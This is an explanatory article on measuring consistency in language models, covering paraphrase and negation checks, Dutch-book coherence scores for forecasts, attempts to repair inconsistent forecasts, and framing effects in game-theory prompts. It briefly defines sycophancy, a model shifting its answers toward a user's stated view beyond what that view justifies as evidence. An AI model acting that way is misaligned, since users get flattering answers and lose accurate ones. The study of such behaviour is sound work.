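# Consistent answers to equivalent questions in AI systems, and how they fit with learning from evidence

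## What does it mean to answer equivalent questions consistently?

A language model is a computer program that responds to text, called a prompt, with text. It is *consistent* if its answers to related questions fit together as the questions require. For example, it should give the same answer to two wordings of the same question. A person can check this without knowing which answer is right. Researchers measure consistency in AI systems, and some train systems to be more consistent. But learning from experience sometimes requires changing an answer, and a system that has learned to keep its answer when the wording changes may also keep it when the facts change.

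Suppose someone asks a forecaster, either a person or a model, whether a bridge will be finished by 30 June, and the forecaster answers 70%. This probability is a degree of belief, where 0% means certainty that something will not happen and 100% means certainty that it will. A minute later, someone else asks whether the bridge will still be unfinished on 1 July. If both questions depend on whether the bridge is finished at midnight between the two days, the forecaster must answer 30% to be consistent. If an inspector then reports a fault in the welding, both probabilities should change, but they should still add up to 100%.

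### Paraphrase, logical equivalence and isomorphism

Two questions are equivalent when, as a matter of logic or meaning, the correct answer to either one determines the correct answer to the other. The simplest case is paraphrase. Any competent speaker can tell that "Will the bridge be finished by June 30?" and "Will the bridge be done by the end of June?" are about the same event.

Logical equivalence is broader, because it can hold between questions that look nothing alike. "Is 58,311 divisible by nine?" and "Do the digits of 58,311 add up to a multiple of nine?" involve different calculations, but they must have the same answer (yes, since the digits add up to 18). Logic also connects the two bridge questions, except that their answers must be opposite. In *Plausible reasoning*, Jaynes (2003) designs an imaginary robot that reasons under uncertainty, and requires it to find two statements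 equally plausible whenever they must be true or false together, even if the proof that they match took "immense mathematical labor". That standard suits an ideal reasoner. A person who has never met the rule for nines may answer the two questions differently only because they haven't done the calculation, which is easier to excuse than giving different answers to a question and its paraphrase.

Isomorphic problems are decision problems with the same options, chances and payoffs but different names or stories. For example, a contractor chooses between a sure bonus of £10,000 and an even chance of £20,000, while a fisherman chooses between a buyer who offers £10,000 for the catch and an auction with an even chance of £20,000. The two questions are not logically equivalent, because no fact about the contractor determines any fact about the fisherman. But they have the same structure, so someone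 who cares only about the money should choose the same way in both. Jaynes has a corresponding rule for beliefs. If his imagined robot has the same knowledge in two problems except for the labels, it must assign the same plausibilities in both.

### The general form of a check

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put all such tests into one form. If the questions stand in relation R, the answers must stand in relation S. For questions x₁ and x₂ with answers y₁ and y₂, the score is

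φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1

where the bracketed term equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The arrow means "if, then", and an if-then statement of this kind is false only when the first part holds and the second fails. Related questions with clashing answers therefore score −1, and everything else scores 0. Unrelated questions pass automatically, so a test full of badly matched pairs would flatter any model.

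Two kinds of consistency check are common. *Invariance* means that the answer stays the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter, such as a paraphrase. If f is the model and g is the change to the input, then f(g(x)) = f(x). *Equivariance* means that the answer changes in a fixed way that matches the change in the question, so f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the change to the answer. In the bridge example, g turns "finished by 30 June" into "still unfinished on 1 July", and g′ subtracts the first answer from 100%.

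| Relation R between the questions | Example | Relation S between the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Finished by 30 June; done by the end of June | Equal |
| Negation | Finished by 30 June; still unfinished on 1 July | Add up to 100% |
| Implication | Finished by 31 May; finished by 30 June | Second at least as high as first |
| Mutual exclusion | Opens in May; opens in June | Add up to 100% at most |
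| Isomorphism | Sure bonus or gamble; sure sale or auction | Same choice |

The relation required between the answers has to closely fit the relation between the questions. For statements that contradict each other, Pres and colleagues ask for one verdict of "true" and one of "false". That works for a statement and its exact negation. But "the bridge will open in May" and "the bridge will open in June" also can't both be true, and both are false if it opens in August. A check that required opposite verdicts would then count two correct answers as inconsistent.

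Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency, with some definitions contradicting others. The term "self-consistency" is especially ambiguous. Pres and colleagues use it for all the checks above, while many other papers use it for a majority vote over samples, which means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

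### Why single answers are not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a chance difference early in that reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

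Two answers can therefore differ even when the prompt is the same. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the bridge question in 70% of runs and "no" in the rest. Two runs of the identical prompt will then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the model also answers "yes" to a paraphrase in 70% of runs, the wording has had no effect, but pairs of answers across the two wordings will still disagree 42% of the time. Pres and colleagues define a model's consistency as the average of φ over sampled answers. For this model the average would be −0.42, and the shortfall would be entirely due to chance. It is fairer to compare the two frequencies of "yes", or to compare disagreement across wordings with disagreement within one wording.

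In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls the spread of answers to one fixed question "prediction noise" and separates it from the noise that comes from which questions a test includes. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise. The observed share of "yes" answers to the bridge prompt will typically miss the true 70% by about 14 percentage points with ten runs and by under 5 with a hundred.

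The conclusion drawn from a consistency test can depend on the baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical cases to DeepSeek-R1 and found that swapping the patient's gender changed the answer in 14.9% of them. Rewording a single sentence changed it in 14.1%, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of bias. They argue that the effect of any edit should be compared with that of rewording, and that it should probably also exceed the variation from rerunning the unchanged prompt. For free-form text, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports an average similarity across 42 models of 0.781 between answers to a prompt and answers to its paraphrases. Answers to one unchanged prompt had a similarity of only 0.821, so rewording added little variation.

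*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) instead proposes removing chance by taking the likeliest token at every step (temperature 0), so that any remaining difference between paraphrases comes from the wording. This takes little compute, but it hides how close a decision was. If a model gives "yes" a 51% chance on one wording and 49% on another, its probabilities have barely changed, but its answer flips. The setting also doesn't guarantee identical text in practice. The AI company Thinking Machines ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The cause was rounding. A server handles many users' requests together, the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds numbers, and the tiny differences that result can change which token it picks. All 1,000 texts agreed for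 the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so answers should be compared by meaning rather than letter by letter.

### The framing effect in people

People fail these checks too. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine a disease that is expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes stated as deaths. In this version, 400 people die under the certain programme, while the other has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 do. Only 22% of this group chose the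 certain programme, although its outcome is the same in both versions.

Each person saw only one version, so the experiment could not show that any individual gave contradictory answers. The evidence of inconsistency is a gap between two averages, as it is for a model that samples its answers. A gap of 50 points between groups of this size is about ten times what chance would typically produce.

The same paper has a similar pair of problems about money. One group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 42% took the $30 option. Another group was given a two-stage game. Players have a 75% chance of winning nothing in the first stage; those who reach the second receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and must choose between these before the game starts. The overall chances and payoffs are the same as the first group's (80% of 25% is 20%), but 74% took the $30.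 Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people ignored the first stage and felt that the $30 was certain.

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes a study of two treatments for lung cancer. In the study, 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when they read survival rates, and 44% did when they read the corresponding death rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians. These answers violate what the paper calls invariance, the rule that a person's preference between two options should not depend on how someone describes them. The paper notes that people would satisfy this rule if they converted every version into one standard form before choosing. They do this effortlessly with what they see, so a white plate looks round and white from any angle, but they do not do it spontaneously with decisions.

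### Consistent is not correct, and new wording is not new evidence

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that a bridge will be finished by 30 June scores 0.09 if it is finished by then and 0.49 if it is not. A forecaster who says 50% to every question is consistent, because the probabilities for "finished by 30 June" and "still unfinished on 1 July" add up to 100%, and scores 0.25 on both questions whatever happens. A second forecaster who says 90% and 30% is inconsistent, because those add up to 120%. But if the bridge is finished on time, the second forecaster scores 0.01 and 0.09, and is more accurate than the first on both questions.

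Probabilities of 90% and 30% for equivalent questions cannot both be right given the same evidence, and anyone who bet at both could be made to lose whatever happened (a set of bets known as a Dutch book). Consistent answers can still be wrong, however. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) repeatedly asked AI systems for the main themes in the same customer feedback. When the model Claude Opus 4.8 grouped 1,000 records afresh each time, the lists from two runs overlapped by only about 23% on average. When it worked from a stored set of themes, the overlap rose to about 90%. Bagal and colleagues do not claim that the steadier answers were more accurate, and they note that a system "can repeat the same wrong answer." If the stored themes sort the feedback badly, for example, the system will sort it badly each time.

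The other distinction concerns what may move an answer. Evidence is information that is more likely if one answer is true than if another is. A reworded question is ordinarily nothing of the kind, since the second questioner would have used the same words whether or not the work was on schedule. (Wording does sometimes carry information, and a later section takes up those cases.) The inspector's report is different. Suppose inspectors report a welding fault on 20% of bridges that go on to finish on time and on 60% of those that finish late. Of 100 bridges like this one, 70 will be on time and 14 of them will get such a report; 30 will be late and 18 of them will get one. That makes 32 reports of a fault, 14 of them on bridges that finish on time, and 14 out of 32 is about 44%. In symbols this is Bayes' rule,

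P(on time | fault) = P(fault | on time) × P(on time) / P(fault) = 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.32 ≈ 0.44

where the upright bar means "given". Changing a probability in response to evidence is called updating, and Bayes' rule is the standard for it. Jaynes asks both things of the robot: equal plausibilities for equivalent statements, and revised ones whenever new evidence arrives.

It is harder to say whether a user's opinion should change the answer, because its value as evidence depends on who the user is. If the user says the bridge is bound to be late, that is strong evidence from the site foreman and almost none from a passer-by. *Sycophancy* is moving an answer towards what the user believes or wants by more than the user's view justifies as evidence. Pres and colleagues define a stricter check for it, which allows no movement when two versions of a question differ only in the preference the user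 reveals. This check suits the passer-by better than the foreman, whose opinion should move the answer.

Developers can change how a model answers by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Suppose they fine-tune a model until its answers to the two bridge questions are always consistent with each other, and it answers 70% and 30% both before and after the inspector's report. It passes the check on wording both times, but its answers after the report should have been 44% and 56%.

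## How can inconsistency be measured when the right answers are unknown?

When two answers contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) based a testing method on this fact in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They were concerned with systems that outperform people, whose answers are hard for people to grade, and looked for tasks where a person could still recognise a contradiction.

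### Chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions

Chess engines play far better than any human, so Fluri and colleagues began with one, Leela Chess Zero. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If the two players swap pieces and the board is mirrored to match, the game is the same and the rating should be too. The rating should also stay the same when a board with no pawns and no castling rights is rotated. When a player has only one legal move, the rating before the move should agree with the rating after it.

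Leela passed most of the time. In 400,000 positions from a database of real games, mirroring moved the rating by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.01%. When 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns were rotated and reflected, the corresponding rates were 20.2% and 0.6%. Those rates are higher partly because the researchers recorded the largest gap among several versions of each board, and such positions are also rare in master play. In one of the severe failures, from a real game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move, then put them at 0% once the move was on the board. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that repeatedly altered and recombined the worst positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

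For forecasting, the team put 380 questions, in 1,220 variants, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The checks used negation, paraphrase, quantities that can only move one way (such as the men's 100-metre record in successive years), and Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-4 strongly violated the negation rule on 10.9% of pairs, meaning that its probabilities for a question and its negation added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. GPT-3.5-turbo did so on 52.6%. Randomness in the models' answers explained little of this inconsistency, since asking the same question four times produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as asking four paraphrases.

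GPT-4's 58.8% failure rate on Bayes' rule is not comparable to its much lower rate on negation, because the two checks were scored differently. The score for Bayes' rule was the square root of the gap between the two products that should be equal, so a gap of only 0.04 counted as a strong violation.

People disagree about which legal decisions are right, but they can still agree that a longer criminal record should not help a defendant get bail. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human-rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most flipped half of its "no violation"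 predictions.

### Forecasts as market prices

Each of these checks had its own score, so it was hard to compare the severity of failures on different checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) scores every check in the same unit by treating forecasts as prices and calculating how much a trader could earn from them.

The idea comes from the Dutch book. The forecaster from the previous section gives 90% for "finished by 30 June" and 30% for "still unfinished on 1 July". By those numbers, 90p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the bridge is finished on time, and 30p is fair for a ticket that pays £1 if it is not. If the forecaster buys both tickets at those prices, they pay £1.20 and collect £1 whatever happens, losing 20p.

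A trader who could repeat this at fixed prices would earn without limit, so every inconsistency, however slight, would look infinitely bad. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market whose prices move as the trader trades. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. The violation score V is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee, whatever the outcome. For an event with stated probability p and its negation with stated probability q, this works out as

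V(p, q) = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

If p and q add up to 1, the expression in the outer brackets equals 1 and the score is zero. If the forecaster instead gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the trader does best by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.107 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't happen, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 either way. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 it is only about 0.0001, so an error a tenth as large gives roughly a hundredth of the profit. The same error also scores higher when a forecast is close to certain. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss by 0.1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but they score about 0.057, because a forecast of 0.01 is a much stronger claim than a forecast of 0.5.

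A useful measure has to tolerate small inconsistencies. An election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next can still be useful, but it is inconsistent under the strict definition. Nearly every real forecaster would also fail that definition, so it does little to help rank them. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed only when the score reaches 0.01, about the level of the 0.5 and 0.6 example. They also use a second score, which measures how many standard deviations a set of forecasts lies from what a consistent but noisy forecaster would produce.

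They defined ten checks and ran them on language models from 2024, using questions from prediction websites and others generated from news articles. The table shows six of the checks, with failure rates on the website questions for o1-mini, which was then one of OpenAI's best reasoning models. F(P) is the forecast for event P.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | o1-mini's failures |
|---|---|---|
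| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 56% |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 27% |
| And | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | 24% |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 41% |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × F(not Q) | 47% |

The last check is whether a forecast equals the average of what it would become after each possible piece of evidence, weighted by how likely that evidence is. In the bridge example, there was a 32% chance of a report of a welding fault, which would lower the forecast from 70% to 44%. Without one, the forecast would rise to 82%. These numbers are consistent, since 32% of 44% plus 68% of 82% is about 70%.

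### Checking every bet at once

A forecaster can pass many small checks and still be inconsistent overall. Suppose the bridge must open in May, in June or later, and the forecaster gives each possibility 40%. Any two of these add up to 80%, which is allowed for events that exclude each other, but all three add up to 120%.

A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti deals with the whole set together. Stated probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent, meaning that some single probability distribution could have produced them all, if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out the value of the "only if" and the "if" together: forecasts that leave no Dutch book cannot fail any further test of coherence on the same questions. (Andrews also proposes the Dutch-book profit as a penalty in training, a use that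 belongs to a later section.)

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned the theorem into a measurement. They list every outcome that the questions can tell apart. For each outcome j and event i, Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 otherwise. A bettor puts a stake bᵢ on each event at the model's stated probability pᵢ, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The measure is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee:

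profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1

The limit on stakes keeps the profit finite. This is a linear program, a type of maximisation problem that computers solve quickly.

One of their examples concerns the next day's return on a stock, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for about 0.2611 in all, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for about 0.2722. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one of the bought tickets pays a third, which covers the third the bettor owes on the sold one. If it lands anywhere else, no ticket pays. Either way, the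 bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111.

The same number measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. The smallest adjustment that makes them coherent is to raise the forecasts for both narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lower the forecast for the wide one by 0.0111. The narrow forecasts, 0.4111 and 0.3944, then add up to the wide one, 0.8056, allowing for rounding.

### How incoherent current models are

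Andrews and Sarkar applied this to 15 models and 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date in late 2025, and collected 365,100 answers. They gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. In the basic set-up, the model then answered 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session, as unconnected users might ask them.

Their main test subject was GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download. It was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. Rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005. Chance was not the main cause of the profit either, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, about a hundred times as much, so a bettor could have guaranteed a profit of about a fifth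 of the total stake.

Questions with more logical links between them produced more incoherence. When the researchers added questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply, the bettor's profit rose by 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower this measure, though, because the bettor can ignore the new ones, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. Some sets contained all the pieces of a larger event, whose probabilities had to add up to that of the whole, while others contained questions about different events. Profits were higher in the linked sets, by 0.0010 for pairs of stocks and 0.0021 for pairs of days.

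Irrelevant remarks could also raise incoherence, in the worst cases about tenfold. The researchers attached a short note to each question, supposedly from the person asking. GPT-OSS-120B became measurably less coherent when the note mentioned having coffee that morning or a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases came from a note of general optimism and from one in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". This last note accompanied both the question about an event and the question about its opposite, so if it pulled both answers towards 70%, they would no longer add up to 100%.

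Relevant information did not reliably help. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent, but a news headline about the company made them less so, as did instructions on how to forecast. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence, so the model could evidently make the forecasts fit together when they appeared together. The amount of incoherence a test finds therefore depends heavily on how the questions are asked. This may help to explain the more favourable result in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which found that most of the models it tested correctly handled sets of prediction markets where one outcome excludes or includes another.

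The measured inconsistency also depends on how the tester obtains a probability. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a case and a yes-or-no question and returns a probability instead of text. They used 160 cases, each with exactly one correct label out of three, and asked about every label in both positive and negative form. Jev's probabilities for the two forms should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. To see how much of that was noise, they asked every question twice and estimated that a perfectly coherent system with Jev's run-to-run variation would be off by 0.013. Most of the error was a steady bias towards "yes". When Jev was asked about the three labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

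For comparison, Li and colleagues ran the language model Qwen3.8-27B on the same questions. When they used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the first word of its answer, the average miss was 0.293, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model leaned towards "no" for both a statement and its negation. When they asked it to write down a probability, the average miss fell to 0.122 and the bias was towards "yes" instead. The score therefore depends on both the model and the method of questioning. They tested negations but not paraphrases, so some of what they measured may be sensitivity to wording in general.

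### Does consistency go with accuracy?

An inconsistency measure that needs no right answers is most useful if it also helps identify which forecasters are usually right. Paleka and colleagues compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions whose outcomes were known. Higher scores are worse on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent models tended to be more accurate. Averaged over all ten checks, the correlation for the trading score was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. For their second inconsistency score, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66.

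The correlations differed widely between individual checks. For the conditional check they were 0.92 and 0.71. For negation they were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that handled negation better were, if anything, less accurate. These figures come from fewer than 15 forecasters, several of them the same model with and without written reasoning. Capability is also an obvious common cause, since a more capable model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below those for the trading score.

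In Andrews and Sarkar's study, ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean the same order). Coherence separated the models much more sharply than accuracy did, with 101 of the 105 pairs of models differing clearly in guaranteed profit and only 32 in Brier score. Fewer pairs differed in Brier score because daily stock returns are so unpredictable that even the best forecaster gains little. The training data of some newer models may have included the outcomes, which could have inflated their accuracy.

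*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model trained for accuracy on the outcomes of past questions. On the trading score, the model improved with training on seven of the eight checks reported. Violations of the "and" rule fell by 75%, but violations of the negation rule rose by 46%. Learning to forecast evidently improves some kinds of consistency, but not all.

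### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

None of this shows that making a given forecaster more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it writes a related one, such as its negation, and gets the base model's forecast for both. It then treats the forecasts as prices, calculates the consistent prices that the trader in their market would move them to, and returns the new price for the original question. For a question and its paraphrase, this amounts to averaging the log odds of the two forecasts.

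Even the check used for the repair is not certain to pass afterwards. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The repaired forecast for the first is about 0.55 and for the second about 0.65, so they still disagree. Repeating the repair on its own output narrows the gap, but the cost multiplies. Using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and four rounds would take 49⁴, or roughly $2,500 a question even with a cheap model. The researchers therefore tried only a few checks, with GPT-4o-mini as the base model. These are results on the news questions after four rounds, with lower numbers better in every column:

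| Forecaster | Negation | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Repaired on negation | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Repaired on paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Repaired on both | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Repaired on expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Repairing forecasts to follow the negation rule nearly eliminated violations of that rule, but it more than doubled violations of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Paleka and colleagues concluded that repair did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on the checks they had not repaired. The expected-evidence version modestly improved both, but it also pools forecasts from several questions, and pooling noisy estimates often helps whether or not they become more consistent.

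Fluri and colleagues had run into the same problem with a simpler method. They told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer the two together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Each increase is only five items, too few to show harm, but there is no sign that the improvement extended beyond negation.

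More recent work has done better by using the reasons behind the forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to revise the forecasts of a larger system, which combines GPT-5.1 with web search. The small model reads the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the reasoning for each. Its revisions reduced inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%, about the same as the 2.8% gained by moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set, which removed the inconsistency entirely. Another language model, asked to reconcile the forecasts without special training, also removed the inconsistency entirely but made the Brier score 4% worse. The trained model's gain in accuracy doesn't come from consistency alone, because Yuan and colleagues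 trained it partly on the outcomes of past questions.

### Why a dogmatic forecaster passes every check

A forecaster can pass consistency checks without knowing anything. The forecaster from the previous section who always says 50% also passes the paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, as Paleka and colleagues note. That forecaster fails on a three-way question, because three answers of 50% add up to 150%. But in the test of Jev, a system that gave 1/3 to each single label and 2/3 to its negation would have passed every check, regardless of the case.

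A forecaster who is certain can score as well on consistency as one who is ignorant. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster gives 100% to any event that includes that outcome and 0% to any event that doesn't. The probabilities of an event and its opposite always add up to 100%, since exactly one of them includes the outcome, and the probabilities of the separate parts of a larger event always add up to that of the whole. These probabilities form a valid distribution with all its weight on one outcome, so by de Finetti's theorem no Dutch book against them exists. A bettor would surely win money from this forecaster, but only by knowing something about stocks, and the measure counts only profits that need no such knowledge.

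Also, no evidence can change a probability of 100% under Bayes' rule, so the dogmatist would never learn of the mistake. The conditional and expected-evidence checks can't detect this, because they compare what the forecaster says they would believe if some event happened with other answers given at the same time. A forecaster can pass by saying how a report of a welding fault would change the forecast, but then leave it unchanged when the report arrives.

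## Do models make the same decision when the same problem is described differently?

Besides making forecasts, companies use language models to make choices, such as whether to accept an offer or how to respond to a competitor. A tester can check whether these choices are consistent by describing the same decision in two ways and seeing whether the model picks the same option both times. Checking whether the answers add up to 100% works for probabilities but not for choices.

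### One game, two stories

In game theory, a game is any situation where each player's result depends on what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. This table gives typical payoffs in points, with yours first:

| | They cooperate | They defect |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

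In a single round, you earn more by defecting whatever the other player does. You get 5 points instead of 3 if they cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. The same is true for them. But if you both defect, you get 1 point each, when you could have had 3 each if you had both cooperated.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes two ten-round versions of this game. One names the prisoner's dilemma and offers the options "cooperate" and "defect". The other leaves the game unnamed and offers a choice between cooperating fairly with another person and exploiting them for personal gain. Both include the payoffs shown in the table and an instruction for the model to maximise its own points.

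Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, define when two such descriptions are equivalent. Each action in the game must correspond to exactly one action in the story, and every combination of actions must give each player the same payoff:

uᵢ′(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂)

a₁ and a₂ are the two players' actions, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ translate them into the story's terms, and uᵢ and uᵢ′ are player i's payoffs in the game and in the story. The two sets of payoffs can differ in scale. If payoffs measure how much a player values each outcome, multiplying them all by ten leaves every preference unchanged, as *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out. Multiplying sums of money can change preferences, since someone may be willing to gamble £5 but not £50,000.

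Equal payoffs are enough to require equal choices in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting earns more whatever the player expects. In other games expectations matter. In a *stag hunt*, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and defecting is best if they don't, so it can make sense to cooperate with a friend and not with a stranger. Expectations also matter over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, where the other player can respond to what you did before. If they have read the version with the word "exploit", they may be less willing to defect. Two stories therefore require the same choice only if they match in payoffs, goals, number of rounds and what the player knows about the others. (Decision theory has harder cases, which a later section covers. Models also don't always act on their own expectations, a gap that *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026)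 describes and another section examines.)

A story can also change the payoffs a player assumes. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had a language model turn the table above into stories about politics, business, sport and social life, 100 for each combination of topic, setting and relationship. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44%. But the researchers had told the story-writing model to leave out the payoffs. In one story, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan terms. If both are strict, they have moderate success, and if only one is flexible, it gets a brief boost to its reputation. A reader who thinks success is worth more than the boost may be facing a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma, and would have good reason to cooperate with an ally.

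Stating the payoffs changes the choices models make. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding payoffs to realistic stories raised the share of Nash equilibrium choices by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 14 models. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. When given only the payoffs and no story, models made the equilibrium choice in about 91% of 490 prisoner's dilemmas.

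### The same games among executives and friends

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a benchmark that keeps a game fixed and changes the story around it. They read approximate results off the charts in a 2024 study by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari and did not run any models themselves. The 2024 study ran each model 300 times on each combination of game and story. The table shows how often three models, all now old, cooperated when the story was a business meeting between chief executives and when it was a conversation between friends.

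| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Snowdrift (best to do the opposite of the other player) | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag hunt (best to do the same as the other player) | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Harmony (best to cooperate whatever the other does) | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

Expecting a friend to cooperate is a good reason to cooperate in the stag hunt, but it is a reason to defect in snowdrift and makes no difference in a single prisoner's dilemma. Yet GPT-4 went from never cooperating to almost always cooperating in both snowdrift and the prisoner's dilemma. Expectations can't explain that change in a player who wants only points, though it would make sense for a player who also values the friend's result.

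The benchmark's score for each game is

R = 1 − D / log 2

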